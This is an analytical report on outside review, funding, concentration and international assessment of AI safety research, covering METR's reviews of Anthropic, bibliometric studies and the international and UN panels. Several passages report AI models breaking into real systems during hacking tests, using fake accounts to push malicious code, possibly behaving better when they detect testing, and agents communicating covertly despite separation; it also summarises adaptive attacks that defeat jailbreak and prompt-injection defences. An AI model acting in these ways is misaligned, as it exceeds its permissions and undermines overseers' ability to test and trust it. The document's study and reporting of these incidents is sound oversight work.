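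That last result illustrates what a second tester can add. The comparison makes a trade-off visible, since a company that counts only wrong answers would prefer the Claude models, while one that counts useful answers might not. But the exercise had no control group, so nobody knows how much of this the companies would have found on their own. It also provides very little evidence about international collaboration, because both companies are based in San Francisco and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. If anything, it suggests that a reviewer can be useful without coming from far away.

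### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside group can also examine a company's whole argument that its models are safe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can hardly count as independent.

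METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Some examples omitted from the public version persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

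METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. The difference matters because a risk that is low due to the models' limited abilities will rise as the models improve.

The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it made no redactions. METR had more access for a second assessment, about how far AI is speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of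 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, but the redactions prevent readers from checking much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

### Corrections

Outsiders have sometimes overturned a safety result. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. The inventors had mostly tested their defences against attacks that were not designed to defeat them, and most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and against most of the defences these attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. This is the clearest of the AI cases, because anyone can see whether an attack works, and the critics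 had a strong reason to look for one.

An outside review can also correct an argument before anyone finds a fault in the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little danger of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) later updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report and expected the public version to follow.

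In another case, merely preparing for outside review exposed a mistake. After its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The same outside partner had built and misconfigured the tests behind all four incidents, so hiring an outsider had also introduced a common source of error.

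People notice corrections more than reviews that find nothing, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often outside review helps. They do show that internal checks at well-funded companies can miss errors of this kind.

### A British test of an American model

The evidence from AI safety so far comes mostly from American companies and an American reviewer. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the hacking tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so they are a more direct test of cross-border work. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did then, but has since stopped doing so.

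The institute reported the behaviour in August. In October, it and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day, rather like a many-analysts experiment with two teams. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the newer models' good behaviour in the tests is poor evidence of how they will behave in real use. If only one side had published a report, readers might have seen only one of these explanations.

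It is hard to say how much being foreign helped the British institute. It also had its own staff, public funding and no stake in Anthropic's sales, all of which an American government laboratory could have had. A foreign reviewer is less likely to feel pressure to protect an American company, but it can also lose access more easily, as the institute did for 17 days in September. Separating the effect of nationality from that of independence would require giving domestic and foreign teams the same model, access and time, then comparing the flaws they found.

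## How concentrated is AI safety research, and what would widen it?

Danchev and colleagues checked published claims about drugs and genes against automated experiments and found that the claims held up less often in communities where a few scientists wrote most of the papers. AI safety research is similarly concentrated on some measures but not on others. Two countries produce a large share of the published work, but no single organisation accounts for much more than 1 per cent of it. The researchers who worry most about loss of control are a smaller and more closely connected group, and much of what they write is never published in a journal.

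### Where the papers come from

The most detailed counts of AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2 per cent of all AI research. Thirty per cent had authors at American organisations, 18 per cent at European ones and 12 per cent at Chinese ones. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *AI safety* page now runs to 2024. "Top-cited" here means the most-cited tenth of each year's articles.

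| Years | American share | European share | Chinese share | American share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 19% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 18% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | – | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Much of the apparent halving of the American share in two years can't be real. Thirty per cent of the 45,000 articles for 2018–2023 is 13,500 American articles. The newest edition counts only 11,829 for 2019–2024, yet it also shows American output growing by 66 per cent over that period, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. The most likely explanation is that ETO now counts differently, since its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on authors' affiliations and a new classification of fields.

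Figures from a single edition are safer to compare. From 2019 to 2024, Chinese output grew by 365 per cent, more than five times as fast as American output. Indian output grew by 1,481 per cent from a very small base. The United States leads in top-cited work mostly because it publishes more, since about 14 per cent of both American and Chinese articles are in the most-cited tenth, compared with 4 per cent of Indian articles. Singapore is not among the top ten countries by volume, but more than one in six of its articles are top-cited. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten for either volume or top-cited work.

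Chinese authors are less common in AI safety research than in AI research generally. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that they contributed to 25 per cent of all AI articles and 12 per cent of safety articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's data omit articles published only in Chinese, which may explain part of the gap if Chinese safety researchers publish only in Chinese more often than other Chinese AI researchers do. ETO classifies authors by where they work, not where they come from, so it counts a Kenyan at Berkeley as American.

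ETO defines safety very broadly. It trained a program to find any work related to the topic, and the results include research on gender bias, data poisoning and explainable machine learning. The figures are therefore weak evidence about narrower work on deceptive or uncontrollable models, which could be much more concentrated.

A newer count puts China first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at six leading conferences, a category that covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. China had 812 such papers in 2025, the United States 394 and Singapore 112. A year earlier, the United States had led China by 788 to 322. It is odd that the American total fell by exactly half while the overall number of these papers rose, and another year of data is needed to tell whether the reversal will last.

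### Who works with whom across borders

China has been American safety researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, as Bucknall and colleagues showed, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports a similar pattern in AI research generally, with China the strongest collaborator of researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union in data running to 2024.

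Raw counts of joint papers can mislead, because two countries that publish a lot will share many papers even if neither seeks the other out. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) illustrate this in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* with France's partners in 2021. Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, about 5 per cent of Italy's collaborations. Tunisia wrote only 52 with France, but these were almost 15 per cent of its collaborations. To correct for size, they used almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to estimate how many each pair of countries would share if countries chose partners at random, given their total collaborations and number of partners. They then compared this estimate with the actual number, and did the same for citations.

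By this measure, the United States and China work together less than expected. The gap widened between 2000 and 2021, even though the number of joint papers rose. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A large group of developing and developed countries, including Brazil and Russia, moved closer only to China. Five of them (India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) also moved away from the United States.

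Developing countries have been integrating mainly with China, but between 2017 and 2021 the United States still had stronger-than-expected ties with 46 countries, and China with only 17. The groupings also vary a little between analyses. Australia and Spain grow closer to both powers in one analysis and only to China in another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025. They divide the period into a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise until 2016, a peak of collaboration between 2017 and 2021, and a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. China now publishes the most, but the United States still has more influence over the network's structure. The researchers argue that politics and industrial strategy increasingly drive these changes. Gallo and colleagues' data end just before the split, so they can't confirm it.

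Neither study separates safety papers from the rest. If safety research follows the general pattern, an institution that wants American and Chinese researchers on the same project may do best working through countries with growing ties to both. Singapore often hosts such projects, though by Gallo and colleagues' measure its research has been moving closer to one of the two countries.

### Two fields that study harm from AI

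Many researchers who study harm from AI don't call their subject safety. Those in AI ethics study discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for, and they have their own conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how separate the safety and ethics research communities are.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They classified authors in the same way and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

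Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. If specialists had paired up regardless of field, the figure would be about half. However, the 83.1 per cent seems to leave out every collaboration that involves a mixed author, and 51 per cent of the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent for ethics is 68.2 per cent. That means about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between them. This gives 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83 per cent, but the calculation works only if collaborations with mixed authors are ignored. The study is good evidence that pure specialists rarely work with specialists from the other field, but it doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaboration in safety and ethics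 stays within one field.

A few prolific people hold the whole co-authorship network together, whatever they study. In Roytburg and Miller's data, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The high figure therefore doesn't show that the connection between the two fields is especially fragile. Reachability is better evidence of a divide, since 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

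Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers from the two fields engages with the other field. The model classified 95.4 per cent as "disengagement", and only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields' problems while taking their disagreements seriously. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which is too strong for what they measured, because a paper on a narrow technical method would get the same score if the other field never came up.

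Ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers and engineers reply that a demand for "justice" often gives them nothing specific to build. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separation can be useful, because each community follows its own lines of inquiry without a forced compromise. Independent reviewers are useful for the same reason, but in both cases somebody must eventually compare the results. Both fields now study how to see why a model gave an answer, under the names "transparency" and "interpretability", and either can spend years rediscovering what the other knows. Roytburg and Miller propose, among other remedies, a common benchmark that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly.

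AI safety research is also growing relative to AI ethics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva, who did the work on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, argues that the safety field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people.

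Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva assigned each paper to a single category and put discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias was unlikely to count as safety. Silva would reply that AI companies and institutes make the same distinction. Most developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. The scarcity of race in the safety abstracts is still informative, because the definitions allowed a safety paper on jailbreaks to cover whether a safeguard fails more often for some groups.

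### Is the field too closed?

Nearly half of McLean's interviewees called AI safety too insular, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues the same at length. Much of the field is based in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff are often friends or former colleagues. A large share of its funding comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per pound spent. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism above.

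Such closeness can lead researchers to overrate their field's ideas. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" by AI models with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers quoted say most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods.

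Close ties between reviewers and developers also affect how much weight to give outside reviews. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. These ties didn't stop METR from calling Anthropic's argument inadequate, but people who trained in the same places as the developers may overlook the same things.

Much safety research also reaches readers without formal peer review, as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. Researchers defend this mainly by saying that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to a delay of three years anywhere else. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they can't stand around writing. The reviews are also often poor,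 because overworked academics do them unpaid and some now have ChatGPT write them.

This is a good defence of publishing quickly, particularly when a test concerns one model that its developer will soon replace, but it's a weaker defence of skipping review. Authors can post a paper immediately and then submit it for review, as most machine-learning researchers do. A theory about how future systems will behave should still matter in three months. LessWrong offers fast and detailed criticism, but most of it comes from people who share the author's assumptions. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people once existing members trust them, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

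David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write conference papers. A funder could fix the second problem fairly cheaply by paying for editors and reviewers from neighbouring fields.

Companies are closed in a different way. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. More peer review would not solve this problem, because reviewers see only the papers people write.

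Funding is a common point of failure for AI safety research. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) raises the concern that safety funders' wealth depends heavily on AI companies, through employees' shares, the OpenAI Foundation and individual donors' investments. If those companies' valuations collapsed, groups on several continents could lose funding together, however different their research. Government grants are one way to spread that risk.

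### Grants, fellowships and regional hubs

The largest such attempt is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. The institute's Canadian and Australian counterparts support it, as do charities and companies. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Sixty projects, about 7 per cent of applicants, won grants averaging roughly £450,000.

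The project brought in researchers from other disciplines. One grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another went to a team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. The project did less to spread funding across countries. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so institutions in the other 34 got nothing. Well-known researchers also won grants. Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero received one, and Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, though expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

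The government promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. UK AISI later said on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year. Researchers who move into AI safety from another field need to know that funding will continue after their first grant, so the gap may do more harm than the loss of the money itself. The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the research.

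Smaller schemes target particular gaps. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes the British institute's 20 grants of up to £200,000 for work on protecting hospitals, banks and other systems that society depends on. The institute also opened a £5 million Challenge Fund to researchers in any country, according to Grants Online's *New £5 Million Fund for Research on AI Security (UK / Worldwide)*. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, for example as independent evaluators. Astralis wants a "wider range of democratic countries" to shape AI, so the breadth it seeks is limited to democracies.

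Fellowships can bring in people from outside the usual route of a doctorate or a company internship. cleverhack's *AI Research &amp; AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes for them, most of which require neither a PhD nor earlier publications. Demand is high. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer writes that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A programme that selective can choose unusual people, but it can also fill every place with applicants who resemble its mentors.

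Recruiting people from distant disciplines has proved harder. Two programmes, Refine and PIBBSS, had some trouble finding candidates from the wide range of backgrounds they wanted. One plausible reason is that advice to newcomers describes existing lines of research, which mostly need mathematics or programming, so a biologist or historian would reasonably conclude that the field has no use for them. The Alignment Project's experience suggests that large grants work better than general invitations, because established economists and physicists could apply their own methods without giving up their careers.

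Regional hubs are meant to let researchers work on AI safety without moving. Singapore is the strongest example in Asia outside China. Its government safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, which had 75 top-cited safety articles between 2019 and 2024, more than the University of Washington. In Africa, the ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town have trained local researchers, on a far smaller scale than the British fund. Other new hubs are in places that already have many AI researchers. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, offices and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to people who will attend in person.

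### Models, computing power, visas and language

The companies that own the best models decide who may study them, so money for training isn't enough to let a researcher in Nairobi or Lima work at the forefront of the field. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to do relevant work. Even the companies' own employees sometimes have little more access than academics.

Running experiments on any model takes computing power. AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026) reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. This is a crude measure of computing power, since one data centre can be a hundred times the size of another, but the imbalance is clear. Safety researchers rarely need to train a leading model from scratch, so even modest support can help them considerably. The Alignment Project planned to provide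 up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant for safety work on open-weight models. Researchers can use credits anywhere with a good internet connection, without moving to San Francisco for a job.

Jobs and fellowships in the main centres require people to cross borders. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI, so a year earlier it was still a little over half its 2017 level. Visa rules are an obvious possible cause of so sudden a drop, though better jobs elsewhere could also have contributed. Researchers who stay in Bangalore or São Paulo might build up new centres for safety research there, but only if they can get models and computing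 power without moving; otherwise the field loses them.

Language limits who takes part in AI safety research and which failures researchers notice. The conferences, forums and grant applications mostly use English, and so do the statistics on who publishes. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, leans towards English-language news, so failures reported in other languages are less likely to enter the evidence that researchers work from. Models also often perform worse outside English. In Stanford HAI's report, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when it was given in a regional dialect instead of the standard language. Writing that test required someone who speaks the dialect, though evaluators who don't speak it can run it.

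## How do scientists from many countries write a joint assessment?

In a joint assessment, scientists from many countries read the existing research and state what they know, what they dispute and what most needs study. A researcher in Nairobi or Lima who can't experiment on a leading AI model can still help judge what other people's experiments show. The *International AI Safety Report* covers the risks of the most capable systems. The Singapore Consensus sets out what safety researchers should work on next, and a United Nations panel assesses AI's benefits and social effects as well as its dangers. Dozens of people have to accept each text, so it matters a lot who settles the wording when they disagree.

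### The *International AI Safety Report*

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the International AI Safety Report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

Governments do not choose the authors. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Each participating government nominates one member of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Officials wrote these rules for the first report, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice it updated in July 2025, still refers to them while describing work on the second. Together with the account that Bengio, Clare and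 colleagues (2026) give of their own process, they imply these steps:

1. A team of more than 30 people writes the chapters, under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists review early drafts on their own subjects.
3. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations comment on a combined draft.
4. The writers make the changes they consider appropriate. If panel members still disagree after meeting, the Chair decides.
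5. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This process is more international at the commenting stage than at the writing stage. Almost all the writers of the 2026 edition work at institutions in North America or Europe. The 18 companies that reviewed it include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose models it covers, but no Chinese developer. People from Africa, Asia and Latin America take part mainly as nominees, advisers and reviewers. They can correct a draft, but only after others have decided what its chapters cover.

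The nominees are not all AI researchers. For the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. Ireland's expert for the first edition was Ciarán Seoighe, deputy head of the state research funder. He described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. It refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which Bengio and colleagues list elsewhere as 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States, which signed the Bletchley Declaration. An update published between editions a few months earlier, *International AI Safety Report*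 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), had counted 30 countries. The American absence fits the Trump administration's wider retreat from international statements on AI, though there may be another reason. Americans still did much of the work, including researchers from Stanford, Harvard and Princeton.

Most of the 29 governments backing the report did so only by nominating an expert. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even of Bengio. Britain does more than the others, since staff of its AI Security Institute run much of the secretariat.

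### How the writers grade evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. When its authors call something "very likely", they mean a probability of at least 90 per cent. The rules for the AI report contain no such scale. Writers must cite only high-quality sources, though these need not be peer-reviewed because the field moves so fast, and must state where experts agree and disagree.

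Bengio and colleagues mostly describe the strength of the evidence in words. For example, they call the evidence of harms from AI-generated media robust, whereas much of the evidence about future systems comes from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. They also mark citations of companies' own publications with an asterisk. Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence supports a claim, but two readers could form very different ideas of how probable the claim is.

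Evidence also goes out of date while people review it. The 2026 edition covers work published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of three to eight. Bengio's team publishes shorter updates between editions, which reduces this delay.

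### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought researchers together in April 2025, and again on 18 and 19 May 2026, to agree on what AI safety research most needs. For the second document, published in July 2026, the writers started from proposals in the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a steering committee and everyone at the conference, then revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. Casper and Mindermann, two of the lead writers, say the aim was to collect points of broad consensus among diverse researchers.

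More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore meeting in 2026, compared with 88 people from 11 countries a year earlier. Far more countries nominated experts for the *International AI Safety Report*, but the Singapore meeting included staff of Chinese companies missing from the report's list of reviewers. Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei commented on the same draft as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. They all took part as individuals, so their employers have not promised to fund or adopt anything.

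The leadership also became broader. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists a planning committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing. All eight stayed for 2026 and six people joined, so five of the 14 members now come from Chinese organisations. Another new member represents the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American AI companies.

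The most visible change in the text is the fourth research area, societal resilience. In 2025 the subject took up about a page at the end of the chapter on controlling AI systems. A year later it had its own six-page chapter, which also covered the monitoring of AI across society, previously part of the control chapter. The new chapter added a section on infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways of identifying an agent so that people can trace its actions. The change is partly a rearrangement, but a separate heading makes it easier for funders to notice that the topic has no budget.

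A guide for policymakers in the 2026 edition sorts the research priorities by the harm they address, and the needs differ widely. For biological weapons, researchers still need studies that measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker. For child sexual abuse images, the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common tools, so more research will help relatively little.

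### From research priorities to ten principles

The main Singapore report covers what researchers should study, and its companion report on AI agents covers how developers and the organisations that use agents should manage them. The companion report's writers drew on academic research, the practices of leading developers and official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. They grouped the results under ten principles, each described here in plain terms.

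| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give the agent only the access its task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Make it possible to tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| | Auditability | Keep records that others can inspect |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Check that the agent works as intended before relying on it |
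| | Adversarial resilience | Prepare it for deliberate attacks |
| | Multi-agent stability | Prevent failures that arise when agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Keep checking it while it works |
| | Interruptibility | Make sure people can stop it |
| | Legibility | Make its behaviour understandable |
| | Human oversight | Keep people responsible for supervising it |

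The main report calls for more research on sandboxing, for example, which means confining an agent so that its mistakes do no damage outside. A company can follow the principle of least privilege today, without waiting for that research, by not giving a scheduling agent the password to its payment system.

Other principles are much harder to follow. Casper and Mindermann write that some principles already have working tools, but that the practices for groups of agents, and for products that combine agents from several suppliers, still need research. A company told to ensure "multi-agent stability" may reasonably not know how. In the July 2026 tests, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate even though the company had meant to keep them apart.

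A non-binding list of good practices is still closer to a common rule than a list of open questions is. It also needs a different kind of scrutiny. It makes sense to ask developers, who know which practices are workable, but they have little reason to volunteer an expensive one that none of them follows yet.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN's open call for members then drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the selection took account of expertise, discipline, region, gender and nominations from governments, and no more than two members could share a nationality. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elected two co-chairs,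 Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Eight of the panel's 40 members are from African countries, but the panel lists people by nationality rather than workplace. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, is at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, is at Princeton. Their backgrounds may well lead them to notice things their colleagues miss, but the members' working environments are less varied than their nationalities.

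The panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can issue briefs on particular subjects. It may not cover military uses or tell governments which policies to adopt. It presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that also has no regulatory powers. Bengio's other report, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's work. It dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental damage.

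The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, a preliminary report, in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A safeguard built around American fraud could miss a scam in East Africa that uses a local language and mobile money. The panel also admitted large gaps, including very little evidence on whether current AI governance works.

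The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as an unedited advance version on 21 September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains that the brief does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

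The three assessments differ most in who chooses the scientists and who settles the text.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | Singapore Consensus | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable AI | Priorities for technical safety research | All non-military opportunities, risks and effects |
| Who takes part | Writers chosen by the Chair, and advisers nominated by governments | Participants in a conference organised by Singapore | 40 people appointed by the General Assembly |
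| Who settles the wording | The Chair | Writers, after several rounds of comments | The panel's members |
| Governments' part in the text | They comment through nominees | Some officials comment as individuals | No power of approval |
| What happens to dissent | Advisers can ask for a footnote or appendix | The text concentrates on points of broad agreement | A general notice that members need not endorse every point |

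Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Sweden's Umeå University, object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not shown how it protects its independence from governments and industry. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry, paid for much of the work, but the panel did not publish the amounts or any conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the preliminary report does not include their declarations.

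The panel is better protected from government influence than this criticism suggests. The UN states that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, and governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The complaint about money and declarations is stronger, but the panel could answer it by publishing this information.

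### Does consensus make assessments too mild?

The UK government said in a press release that the rules for the *International AI Safety Report* took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC. The rules leave out the IPCC's most contested procedure, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Critics have long argued that the need for agreement makes climate assessments understate the danger. Their usual example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow into the sea much faster, because scientists had no agreed way of estimating that. The report mentioned the omission, but anyone who looked only at the numbers could take 59 centimetres for the worst case. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues examined several examples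 and suggested that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

The pattern has exceptions. When Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later compared old climate models with measured temperatures, they found that most of the models had predicted global warming fairly well. Brysse and colleagues attributed much of the caution to scientists' own habits of restraint and scepticism, and leaving the faster ice flow out of the 2007 range did not require a government veto. AI panels could therefore be too cautious even if they keep governments away from the text.

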